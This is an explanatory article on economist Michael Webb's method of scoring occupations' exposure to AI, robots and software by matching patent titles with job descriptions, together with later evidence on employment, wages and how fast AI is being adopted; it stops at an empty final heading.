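# Michael Webb on how AI affects jobs, wages and growth

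## Who is Michael Webb, and how did he measure a job's exposure to technology?

Michael Webb is an economist known for a method of estimating which occupations a new technology could affect. The method compares the wording of patents with that of job descriptions. A job that consists largely of diagnosing disease gets a high exposure score if inventors have patented many ways of diagnosing disease by machine. While at Stanford University, Webb applied the method to robots, ordinary software and artificial intelligence in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019). He also co-wrote "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a much-discussed paper on the falling productivity of research.

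Webb studied at Balliol College, Oxford, and at MIT, and began a PhD in economics at Stanford in 2014. He has also been an organ scholar, an epidemiology researcher at Harvard, and a war correspondent in Afghanistan for *The Economist* (Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues, 2023). The fullest account of his career and opinions is that source, *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an August 2023 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He says he decided at the start of his doctorate that AI was the most important question anyone could study, and turned all his research towards it.

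That led to several years as a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he worked on a confidential exercise forecasting what AI would be able to do and when. In 2017 he asked colleagues there when a program would be able to write an undergraduate essay on the philosopher Michel Foucault, a task that had given Webb the hardest week of his degree. They all guessed the 2040s or so. A few years later he typed his old essay title into a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and got back a passable essay. He takes this as a warning that AI could advance much faster than he forecasts.

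After DeepMind, Webb became a senior aide to the British politician Rishi Sunak. He covered AI, the science budget, higher education, the economic response to COVID and the creation of ARIA, a new government agency for funding research. By the time of the interview, he had left government and was hiring for Quantum Leap, a venture meant to help people gain expertise much faster in fields he regards as critical.

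### What exposure is, and what it leaves open

Exposure is the degree to which a technology can do the tasks that make up an occupation. One of a doctor's tasks, for example, is "interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition". A high score means that many of a job's tasks resemble things that inventors have built machines to do. A job can score high even if nobody has bought the machines yet, and it may or may not shrink if they do.

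Webb says his scores do not measure adoption. He calls them a leading indicator, and adoption can come much later. *What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and are cost-competitive with people on 0.3% of job tasks.

The scores also cover only direct effects. Spreadsheets took over calculations that people used to do by hand, and comparing patents with job descriptions can in principle detect that. Cars ruined the market for horse breeders without doing any of a horse breeder's tasks, so comparing car patents with a description of horse breeding would not have revealed the threat. The method also cannot identify new tasks that a technology will create, because it starts from a list of the tasks people already do.

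Webb uses a two-level model to examine whether an exposed job gains or loses workers. Tasks combine to make up the work of an occupation, and the work of all occupations combines to make up the economy's output. When a machine takes over a task, each unit of the occupation's work needs fewer human hours. It also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it.

Suppose a bookkeeper spends half the time on each set of accounts entering data, and free software takes over that work. Each set now takes half the labor. If customers want the same number of accounts as before, half the bookkeepers are no longer needed. If they want more than twice as many, bookkeeping employs more people than before.

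In Webb's simulation, the outcome depends on how easily one occupation's work can replace another's, which he labels rho. When rho is above 0.5, occupations are close substitutes, and automating a task raises demand for workers in that occupation. (In the usual notation for models of this kind, a rho of 0.5 means that a 1% fall in the relative price of an occupation's work raises the relative quantity bought by about 2%.) "Substitute" here refers to occupations replacing each other, not machines replacing people. If bookkeeping becomes cheaper and can do some of the work of other office jobs, spending moves towards bookkeeping. But if the economy needs occupations in nearly fixed proportions, cheaper bookkeeping attracts little extra work to replace the hours saved by automation.

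The 0.5 figure is a property of the simulation, not an estimate for any actual occupation. In the model, the same exposure score can accompany a boom or a slump in hiring, so theory alone cannot turn scores into forecasts. Webb needed evidence on what happened to exposed jobs in the past, which required scores for older technologies as well as for AI.

### From patent titles to a score

The three technologies Webb studied (software, robots and AI) overlap, so he had to define each one. With software, a programmer writes out the steps that complete the task. With AI, the programmer writes an algorithm that learns, from data or by trial and error, how to reach the goal. A robot is any physical machine that a computer controls. Economists call a task "routine" if a programmer could write down the steps, as with tracking inventory, and "non-routine" if that is impractical, as with describing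 a picture. By these definitions, software can do only routine tasks, while AI should be able to do some non-routine ones.

In a draft from May 2019, Webb also considered which tasks would suit the machine learning of the time. It needed plentiful data, which a power plant's sensors supply but a doctor's conversation with a patient usually does not. It also needed a goal that a computer could check, such as energy efficiency, and would do poorly with one like writing a good corporate strategy. And it could act only by sending electronic commands to other systems, which is little help to an executive recruiter, whose work depends on knowing people. This is a fair picture of AI in 2019, before large language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text) loosened these limits, especially the first. None of this reasoning enters Webb's exposure scores, which come from the patents.

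Webb first selects patents for AI, software and robots. No official patent category corresponds to any of these technologies, so he searches titles and abstracts for keywords. A patent with "neural network" in either, for example, counts as an AI patent. He takes his software keywords from earlier research and chooses those for AI and robots by hand. Where an inventor has filed several related documents for the same invention, Webb keeps only the earliest.

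He then uses only the title of each of these patents. A title such as "Method for diagnosing diseases" tends to state what the invention is for, whereas the abstract and legal claims are full of technical detail about how it works. That detail would dominate the comparison with job descriptions.

Webb then uses a dependency parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find each verb in the title and its direct object. He stores these as a verb-noun pair, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" yields (diagnose, disease) and "Method for recognizing aircraft" yields (recognize, aircraft). He reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "predicting" and "predicted" both become "predict", and drops verbs like "use" and "have" that carry no information about what a machine can do. The most common verbs look right for each technology. They include recognize, predict and detect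 for AI, record and store for software, and clean, weld and move for robots.

Exact matches between patents and job descriptions would be rare, because people have many words for the same thing. Webb groups the nouns using WordNet, a database of English that arranges nouns in a tree, from the most general concept at the top to very specific ones at the bottom. He replaces each noun with the category above it at level 3, so that (diagnose, disease) in a patent can match (diagnose, condition) in a job description. The level is a compromise, because a higher one would group nearly all nouns together and make every job that involves "moving" something look alike, while at a lower one most pairs would match nothing.

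Webb computes each grouped pair's share of all the pairs he extracted from that technology's patents. If pairs similar to (diagnose, disease) make up 0.1% of the pairs in AI patent titles, the pair gets a value of 0.001.

The descriptions of jobs come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Webb runs the same parser over every task. "Interpret tests to diagnose patient's condition" gives (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition), and most occupations give 20 to 40 pairs altogether. Each pair takes the value that it has in the patents, and the occupation's score is the average of those values, with more weight on the tasks that matter more to the job:

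**Exposure of occupation i to technology t = Σₖ [ wₖ × Σ꜀ f(c, t) ] ÷ Σₖ [ wₖ × nₖ ]**

Here k indexes the tasks of occupation i, and wₖ is the weight of task k, based on its importance to the occupation. The index c covers the verb-noun pairs in each task's description, f(c, t) is the share of technology t's patent pairs that are similar to c, and nₖ is the number of pairs in task k. The numerator adds up the patent shares and the denominator counts the pairs, both with the same task weights.

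Webb illustrates the calculation with precision agriculture technicians, who use sensors and mapping data to help farmers decide what to do with each part of a field. One of their tasks begins "analyze geospatial data to determine agricultural implications", which contains the pairs (analyze, data) and (determine, implication). Webb prints six of the occupation's 22 tasks. For those six, the weighted sum of the patent shares is about 0.134%, and the weighted count of pairs is 0.55. Dividing the sum by the count gives about 0.24%, so a typical pair in these six tasks belongs to a group that makes up about a quarter of one percent of what AI patents describe.

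This score is only partial, since the other sixteen tasks could pull the average up or down. The number has no natural unit and is useful only for ranking occupations, which is why Webb works with percentiles. It doesn't mean that AI can do 0.24% of the technician's job. A task scores high when many inventors have patented something similar, so a task that a single invention handles perfectly could score lower than one that thousands of inventors have attempted with middling success.

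### Why patents?

The usual alternatives in 2019 were to ask experts which jobs they thought a computer could do, or to choose a few O\*NET ratings, such as how much upper-body strength a job takes, as a guide to what machines can do. Webb distrusted both, even when he would have been the one making the judgment. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that thousands of inventors have already thought about what is worth automating, and that patents record their conclusions.

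Webb's first argument for using patents is that inventors have money at stake. Filing a patent costs roughly $10,000 to $20,000, so an inventor is unlikely to file without some confidence in the idea. His second is that inventors usually file before anyone has adopted the technology, at the start of an adoption curve that may last twenty years, so patents are forward-looking without being pure speculation. His third is that patents go back centuries, so anyone who doubts the method can run it on an old technology and compare the scores with what happened.

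The first argument seems the weakest. A large company can easily afford a filing fee of that size, and companies also patent things to block competitors or to gain bargaining power. Paying the fee shows that somebody thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that they expected it to cost less than a worker. The argument from history is much better. If the scores correlate with later changes in jobs, patents contain useful information regardless of why inventors filed them.

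Some of the checks on Webb's method are informal. It ranks parking lot attendants as highly exposed to software, and ticket machines did take over much of their work. It ranks barbers and podiatrists as barely exposed. In the May 2019 draft, Webb also compared his results with two careful earlier studies, one by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane on computers and routine work, and another by Dana Remus and Frank Levy on what AI could do in law firms. He reports that his method reproduces their main results using only patents and job descriptions. He has also done some work on steam and electricity, but left it out of the paper, partly because someone would first have to digitize the old documents.

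### The test on robots and software

Agreement with other researchers about which tasks a machine can do is not evidence about employment. In the later version of the paper, which he last revised in January 2020, Webb also examined whether the occupations that scored high for robots and software lost jobs and pay between 1980 and 2010.

Each observation in this test is an occupation within an industry, so welders in car manufacturing are one observation and welders in shipbuilding are another. Webb includes industry fixed effects, so he compares occupations only with others in the same industry. If an entire industry shrinks because of cheap imports, he does not attribute that decline to robots. He also controls for other differences between the jobs.

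Each regression coefficient is the change in employment or wages that goes with one additional percentile of exposure. Webb compares a job at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th. These are 50 points apart, so the difference between them is 50 times the coefficient. For instance, a coefficient of −0.36% per point gives a difference of −18%. The ranges below cover his different specifications, and the right-hand column shows the coefficients his results imply.

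| Technology and outcome | Difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles | Implied coefficient, per percentile point |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, employment share | 9–18% lower | −0.18% to −0.36% |
| Robots, wages | 8–14% lower | −0.16% to −0.28% |
| Software, employment share | 7–11% lower | −0.14% to −0.22% |
| Software, wages | 2–6% lower | −0.04% to −0.12% |

These differences are substantial and all in the same direction. In the two-level model, the historical cases seem to be ones where the labor saved outweighed the growth in demand. Anthropic started from what robots can do today instead of from patents, and also found that jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in wages and employment over the past 50 years. Webb's result is therefore less likely to be an accident of how he handled the patent texts.

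It does not make either result causal. Nobody assigned robots to occupations at random. Inventors choose which jobs to target, and they may choose ones that are expensive, standardized or already declining for other reasons. The work most exposed to robots is mostly low-paid manual work, and between 1980 and 2010 it also faced competition from imports and the decline of trade unions. Industry fixed effects remove only the part of these pressures that affected everyone in an industry equally. If a car company moved its assembly work abroad and kept its designers at home, the assemblers' jobs would disappear from the American data, and the regression could attribute some of the loss to robots. Controls help to the extent that they capture such factors, but no one can be sure they capture all of them.

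Webb measures an occupation's share of employment, which can fall even while its number of workers rises, if other jobs grow faster. He also compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. If robots made the whole economy richer and created work everywhere, both groups would gain, and the difference between them would not reflect it. So the test cannot show whether robots or software reduced the total number of jobs, and the 18% is not the share of workers whom robots put out of work.

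The distinction matters because he then applies the relationships he estimated for robots and software to the AI scores, assuming that AI will replace people in the way those technologies did. A correlation can be good enough for such a forecast, but only if whatever produced it in the past also applies to AI.

### Errors that Webb reports

Webb acknowledges that the scores for individual jobs can be wrong. The method treats elevator installers as if they welded cars, presumably because the compartment of an elevator is also called a car, and so it overstates their exposure to robots. Grouping nouns into broad categories makes such mistakes more likely because it discards detail. The parser also introduces errors, since it gets about 92% of grammatical relations right on a standard benchmark.

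In the interview he calls his measure "very noisy" and says there are plenty of bad things about patents, whose quirks can distort the score of any particular job. He averages over many occupations, grouped by pay or education, in the hope that the mistakes cancel out. That works for random mistakes, like the elevator installers, but not for mistakes that all lean in one direction. Webb names an important source of these, which is that his patents date from before 2020, when inventors had not yet seen what a model like GPT-4 could do with text and had filed relatively few patents on that kind of work. Jobs that consist mainly of writing could therefore score too low as a group, and averaging within the group would not correct it.

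## Which jobs did he find exposed to AI, and has later evidence agreed?

Webb found that exposure to AI rises with pay until about the 90th percentile of wages and then falls. By contrast, exposure to the two older technologies is highest in low-wage jobs (for robots) and middle-wage jobs (for software). Webb had already drawn this distinction in his May 2019 draft, which describes the jobs most exposed to AI as high-wage and "non-routine".

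Webb found that clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers, optometrists, power plant operators and dispatchers are among the occupations most exposed to AI. College teachers, performers, mail carriers, food preparation workers and animal caretakers are among the least exposed. Most of the highly exposed jobs involve judging the state of something, such as a blood sample, an eye or a boiler, from measurements or images. That fits the most common verbs in the AI patents he studied. The least exposed jobs have less in common, since animal caretakers do varied physical work while college teachers and performers face an audience.

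Webb scores occupations, so his results for groups of people depend on which jobs they hold. Graduates, men and older workers have higher average exposure, and young workers have very little. But older workers wouldn't necessarily bear most of the losses. Webb points out that occupations shrink mainly because fewer people enter them, and most entrants are young.

Webb's statements about lawyers are hard to reconcile. In the paper, he describes lawyers and doctors as only lightly exposed. In the 2023 interview, he told Rodriguez and colleagues that exposure peaks at the 88th percentile of pay and dips for chief executives, and he gave lawyers and accountants as examples of exposed, well-paid workers. He had seen GPT-4 by then, so he was probably illustrating the wage pattern with jobs that language models seemed likely to affect. The paper is the better guide to exposure as measured by patents.

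### The inequality projection

Webb uses his results for robots and software to project how AI will affect wages. He multiplies each occupation's percentile of AI exposure by a coefficient from his historical regressions to get a percentage fall in its wage, then applies these falls to the current wage distribution. He does this twice, first assuming that AI exposure lowers wages as software exposure did, and then as robot exposure did.

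The 90:10 ratio (the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th) falls by 4% in the software case and 9% in the robot case, because well-paid jobs are more exposed to AI and their wages fall further. As a rough check, the largest wage coefficients his results imply are −0.12% per percentile point for software and −0.28% for robots. With those coefficients, a gap of just over 30 points in AI exposure between jobs near the top and bottom of the wage distribution would produce the fall in each case.

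The ratio of pay at the 99th percentile to pay at the 90th rises, because the best-paid jobs are less exposed to AI than the ones just below them. Outside lawyers' and executives' offices, the wages of workers in the upper middle of the distribution fall relative to everyone else's.

Webb's projection depends on "the historical pattern of long-run substitution" continuing. The coefficients describe changes over thirty years, so the projection applies to decades, not to the next recession. It leaves out any general rise in productivity and any new work that AI creates. Inequality falls in this calculation only because well-paid people lose, not because anyone at the bottom gains.

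The sign of the coefficient matters more than its size, because the same arithmetic would widen the 90:10 ratio if AI made exposed workers more valuable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a finding by Pizzinelli and colleagues that high earners hold jobs with high exposure to AI but also high potential for AI to complement them. Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) concluded that such complementarity could increase inequality if it is strong.

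### How others used and criticized the scores

Readers have downloaded Webb's paper more than 43,000 times from SSRN, an online library of research papers. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, were early users of his scores. In *What jobs are affected by AI?*, they applied the scores to American workers and places in the same month that Webb dated his paper.

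They standardized the scores, so a positive number means above-average exposure and a negative number means below-average exposure. Brookings reports that people with bachelor's degrees are more than five times as exposed as people with only a high school diploma, and that people with graduate or professional degrees are almost four times as exposed. If these multiples compare standardized scores, as the accompanying charts do, "five times as exposed" means five times as far above the average, not that AI can do five times as many of a graduate's tasks.

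Brookings also found more exposure among men, and attributed women's lower scores to how many of them work in education, health care support and personal care. The 2025 review lists Webb among the studies that found women more exposed, but he found the reverse. Large cities scored higher than rural areas, and some manufacturing regions also scored high because factory workers are exposed along with managers and analysts. Muro and colleagues added that exposure alone does not determine what happens to a job.

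In *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia make the more technical criticism that matching words ignores context, so the "bank" in "data bank" is treated as a bank that holds savings. One example is the elevator installers whom Webb's method mistakes for car welders. Their alternative, the AI Impact measure, uses a neural network to turn each task description, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every task, they find the closest of 24,758 AI patents filed between 2015 and 2022. They count the task as affected if the similarity is above the 90th percentile, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected.

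Under this rule, a task counts as affected if it has one close patent, so it no longer scores higher just because many inventors have worked on it. Cardiovascular technologists rank first, with 16 of their 25 tasks affected, followed by sound engineering technicians, nuclear medicine technologists and air traffic controllers. As in Webb's results, many of the top jobs involve reading images and instruments.

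Septiandri and colleagues also repeated Webb's historical test with their own scores. They associate robots with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages, and software with falls of 10% and 7%. They think Webb's matching picks up irrelevant patents and exaggerates the effects. Their robot results support this, because the estimates are at or below the bottom of his ranges, but their software results don't, because the fall in wages is larger than any of his. All four of their estimates have the same sign as his, which is some evidence that the historical result does not depend on verb-noun pairs.

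### How the rankings compare with later measures

Two other well-known measures do not use patents. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling. They asked crowdworkers how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities listed in O\*NET, such as inductive reasoning or arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities closely related to AI. In the OpenAI paper "GPTs are GPTs", Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality, and used GPT-4 for one set of ratings.

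The 2025 review put these measures on a common list of occupations:

| Measure | Source of information about AI | Five most exposed occupations | Correlation with log median wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Titles of AI patents | Marine engineers and naval architects; water treatment plant operators; astronomers; physicists; atmospheric and space scientists | 0.27 |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowdworkers' ratings of AI applications against abilities | Genetic counselors; financial examiners; actuaries; budget analysts; procurement clerks | 0.54 |
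| Eloundou and colleagues | Ratings of whether a language model speeds up a task | Survey researchers; interpreters and translators; public relations specialists; writers and authors; animal scientists | 0.42 |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Titles and abstracts of AI patents | Cardiovascular technologists; sound engineering technicians; nuclear medicine technologists; air traffic controllers; MRI technologists | 0.18 |

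(Webb's five differ from the jobs he names in the paper, probably because the review uses another classification of occupations. All five have the maximum score of 100.)

All four measures give higher scores to better-paid work, but no occupation appears in more than one of the lists. In 2023 Webb said that the OpenAI paper had reproduced his graph of exposure against pay almost exactly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* confirms the general shape, in which exposure rises with pay and then dips for the best-paid jobs. But the graph shows only the average exposure at each level of pay, so two indices could match even if one gave high scores to physicists and the other to public relations specialists. The agreement therefore offers some support for using the measures to study wage inequality, but not for using them to choose a career.

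Measures that don't use patents agree more closely on individual occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's index and a measure of exposure to language models. The evidence for Webb's scores is looser. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) bases its ratings on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. These ratings correlate positively with Webb's AI scores and negatively with his robot and software scores, so his separation of the three technologies seems to capture a real difference.

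A later study also supports Webb's finding about robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) scored occupations against 16 capabilities that robots have or may acquire, without using patents. They too found the highest exposure in jobs with low wages and low educational requirements.

Two indices can agree with each other and still be wrong about what people do with AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares the Eloundou scores with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which is based on actual use of its model Claude. The correlation across 756 occupational groups is 0.64, so the Eloundou scores account for only about 41% of the variation in observed exposure, although they were designed for language models.

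The rankings differ most on work with words. Translators and writers are near the top of the Eloundou ranking, and education scores high with both Eloundou and Felten, while Webb has college teachers near the bottom. The obvious reason is the age of his patents, but the way patents describe inventions probably matters too. The title of a patent on a diagnostic system is likely to mention the disease. But a language model can draft a press release, translate a contract and plan a lesson, so a patent on its design might have a title about processing sequences of data, which matches no job description.

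Better text matching does not solve this problem. Septiandri and colleagues used patents up to 2022 and a much more capable matching method, but proofreaders still ranked among their twenty least affected occupations.

### Does exposure reduce employment?

Webb's projection depends on AI having the same kind of effect as robots and software, whose effects he tested over only three decades. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American occupations from 1850 onwards. Because the tasks in a job change over such a long period, they had a language model describe each occupation's tasks in each decade, then measured how closely the descriptions resembled the patents of the time.

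Occupations with higher average exposure later had slower employment growth. Inventors may target jobs that are already declining, so Liu and colleagues also used breakthroughs in one field that later led to inventions in another. For example, advances in information storage led to better computing in the 1980s and 1990s. Such inventions are less likely to be a response to an occupation's prospects, so this evidence for a causal effect is stronger than Webb's.

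Among occupations with the same average exposure, however, those whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks did better. Automatic switching took over nearly everything a telephone operator did, and the operators lost their jobs, whereas software that handles an academic economist's expense reports leaves more time for research. Because Webb's score is an average, a job with one highly exposed task and nine safe ones can score the same as a job with ten moderately exposed tasks.

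The effect also varied with the kind of task. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout, while exposure of interpersonal tasks had no clear relationship with employment. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment gains before the computer era and losses after the 1960s. Because AI mostly does cognitive work, the recent record favors Webb's assumption, but the relationship for cognitive tasks has reversed once before.

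Liu and colleagues also project AI's effects, assuming it will automate cognitive tasks that require little experience. Like Webb, they expect demand to shift towards lower-paid occupations. But they also expect it to shift towards occupations with more men, whereas Webb's scores indicate that men are more exposed to AI than women.

Evidence on AI from before ChatGPT is less favorable to Webb. The 2025 review cites Fossen and colleagues (2022), who found that software and robots were associated with lower wages in the United States but AI with higher ones. It also cites Baek and Lee (2025), who found that in South Korea, occupations with high Felten scores had more employment, though the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they added controls. The American result in particular is evidence against applying the coefficients for robots and software to AI unchanged.

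### Young workers since 2022

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP data on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by their Eloundou scores. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower for this age group than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

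Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright. It has held steady or grown in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid.

Employers did this by hiring less. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than other young workers. This closely matches Webb's caveat that occupations shrink because fewer people enter them. But reduced hiring may be only the first stage. Over the longer periods Liu and colleagues studied, employment also fell among people already in exposed occupations, and the effect of average exposure was larger for older groups.

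The payroll results fit less well with Webb's finding that young workers are barely exposed. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample worked in the two most exposed groups of jobs. The national share is probably lower, because exposed jobs make up a larger share of employment at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. Still, many young people work in office jobs that count as exposed under a measure designed for language models but that a measure based on older AI patents would have missed.

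Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall between the most and least exposed groups drops from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may affect them because it does the kind of work they learned to do. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and had been declining relative to other occupations since mid-2020, before ChatGPT existed. About 13 points of the 30-point relative decline since that peak only reversed the boom.

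The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The survey's gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference in other industries.

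Other researchers are more skeptical. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the ADP data, where the link remains after accounting for remote work.

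This evidence does not yet support Webb's projection for wages. His 90:10 calculation relies on lower pay in exposed occupations, which has not clearly appeared three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Changes in base pay have differed little with exposure, even for the young workers whom employers are hiring less often. The payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs, so they may miss some of the adjustment.

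## How quickly does he expect AI to spread, and what will it do to jobs and wages?

Webb expects AI to change work enormously, but he told Rodriguez and colleagues that economies usually take decades to absorb a technology of this size, so he would not be surprised that wages have barely moved. He gives no date for AI. He starts with how long earlier technologies took to spread, then considers what could make language models spread faster or slower.

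### Electricity, computers and the telephone exchange

Economists usually date the arrival of electricity to 1894 and that of information technology to 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor. Webb says the two technologies followed the same adoption curve, each taking about 30 years to reach half of full adoption. Computers and software made up almost none of America's capital stock in 1970, about 2% in 1990 and 8% in 2000.

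Part of the delay was the wait for better and cheaper machines, and the rest was the time it took to change everything around them. Steam-powered factories were tall and narrow, while electric motors worked best in wide, single-storey buildings where the owner could put each machine anywhere. Someone who had just built a profitable steam factory had little reason to abandon it, so the biggest gains from electricity, such as the assembly line, came late.

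Webb's most striking example is the telephone exchange, where operators, nearly all of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. He says that automatic switching dates from 1892, that the number of operators peaked in 1920, and that the job disappeared around 1980. He was speaking from memory. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention to 1889 and the last conversion by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, to 1978, so Webb is right that it took about 90 years. (The first automatic exchange opened in 1892.)

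Webb is wrong about the peak in the number of telephone operators. Price (2019) reports in *Goodbye, Operator* that there were about 178,000 in 1920, roughly 342,000 by mid-century and only 40,000 in 1984. The correction helps Webb's case, because AT&T began converting its exchanges in 1919, and demand for calls grew so fast that the number of operators still nearly doubled over the following decades.

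Webb gives two reasons for the delay. Converting an exchange had a large fixed cost, which wasn't worth paying in a village with one operator, and AT&T had built the rest of its business around the operators. Feigenbaum and Gross find evidence for both. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. The company also needed new handsets, directories and accounting methods, and regulators had to approve any price change.

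Their model shows how such connections can block a machine that is cheaper than a worker. Suppose each activity in a firm combines its own task with one central task, such as connecting calls. Automating both tasks saves α, and automating one saves half of that. The firm also saves β if both tasks use the same technology, because they fit together. The cost of an activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do both tasks
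- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the central task
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the central task raises the firm's costs, while automating everything cuts them by almost a quarter. But the firm then has to pay for all the machines and reorganize everything at once. AT&T is therefore a better precedent for a hospital or a bank than for a freelance translator, who can change methods without asking anyone.

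Price adds that small independent companies adopted automatic switching long before AT&T did. AT&T's managers thought operators gave better service and that dialing pushed work onto the customer. They changed their minds after the First World War, when operators' wages rose steeply.

### What could make language models quicker or slower

Webb thinks language models differ from these technologies in several ways. A personal computer did little until someone wrote software for it, and many people bought their first one to run VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program from 1979. GPT-4 could write code, draft emails and answer science questions as soon as it came out. OpenAI had already paid the fixed cost of training it, so a one-person business could start using it for the price of a subscription.

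Language models can also reduce the cost of replacing old software. Webb recalls an Australian bank that spent more than $1 billion on an upgrade. Many banks still depend on programs in COBOL, a language few engineers now know, and GPT-4 could translate these into a modern language. Webb overstates the savings when he says the cost has "now just disappeared", because banks still have to test the new programs, and a mistake could erase money from customers' accounts. But if he is even partly right, AI will speed up the adoption of other technologies as well as its own.

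Against this, he lists several things that have not changed:

- **Professional bodies.** Doctors and lawyers influence the rules on who may do their work. Webb says British doctors resisted video consultations for years, until COVID left no alternative.
- **Liability.** A company can't excuse a death or a missing payment by blaming the AI. A large firm with millions of customers will eventually meet an error that happens 0.1% of the time.
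- **Habit.** A teacher who has spent years developing lessons and marking schemes may not want to replace them, and governments have little control over what happens in a classroom.
- **Waiting.** If the technology improves every year and switching is expensive, a firm may do best to wait and let others make the early mistakes.
- **Few suppliers.** Webb says three providers are not much better than a monopoly, and that prices approach cost only with about ten. He worries that safety rules could keep out smaller competitors and make AI too expensive for many uses.

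The argument about waiting and Webb's claim that language models have almost no fixed cost can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because they can apply to different kinds of use. Light use should spread quickly, since an employee can open a chatbot today at no risk to the company. Reorganization should take longer, because a bank that rebuilds its lending process around AI faces the same costs and dangers as in any large software project.

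To illustrate the power of professional bodies, Webb asked whether it would be legal within ten years for a language model to prescribe medicine. He thought the models of 2023 were already good enough. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, from a short list of topical treatments, without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications. The state has allowed AI prescribing sooner than Webb's account of doctors' lobbying would suggest, but this is only one state and the treatments are low-risk.

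### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, as the economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms use AI more than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the software developer Willison (2026) puts use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

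*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found much higher use, 69%, in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The surveys used different questions and covered different firms, and most American businesses are very small. Both show faster adoption than Webb's 30 years to the halfway point would suggest. But a firm can count as a user if one employee has asked a chatbot one question. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which is consistent with light use rather than reorganization.

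Few firms have noticed any effect on jobs. About nine in ten of the executives reported none over the previous three years. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said AI had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier and across firms of different sizes. The executives do expect AI to reduce employment at their firms, by 0.7% over the next three years.

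These figures support Webb's caution, but he also gives a reason to doubt it. His DeepMind colleagues were wrong by about twenty years on when AI would write a passable essay on Foucault. Afterward, he was unsure whether to expect progress to continue at the recent pace or keep accelerating, and he guessed something in between. The history of electricity shows how slowly firms reorganize around a new technology, but it is little guide to AI, which may soon be able to do much of the reorganizing itself.

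### Why he does not expect mass unemployment

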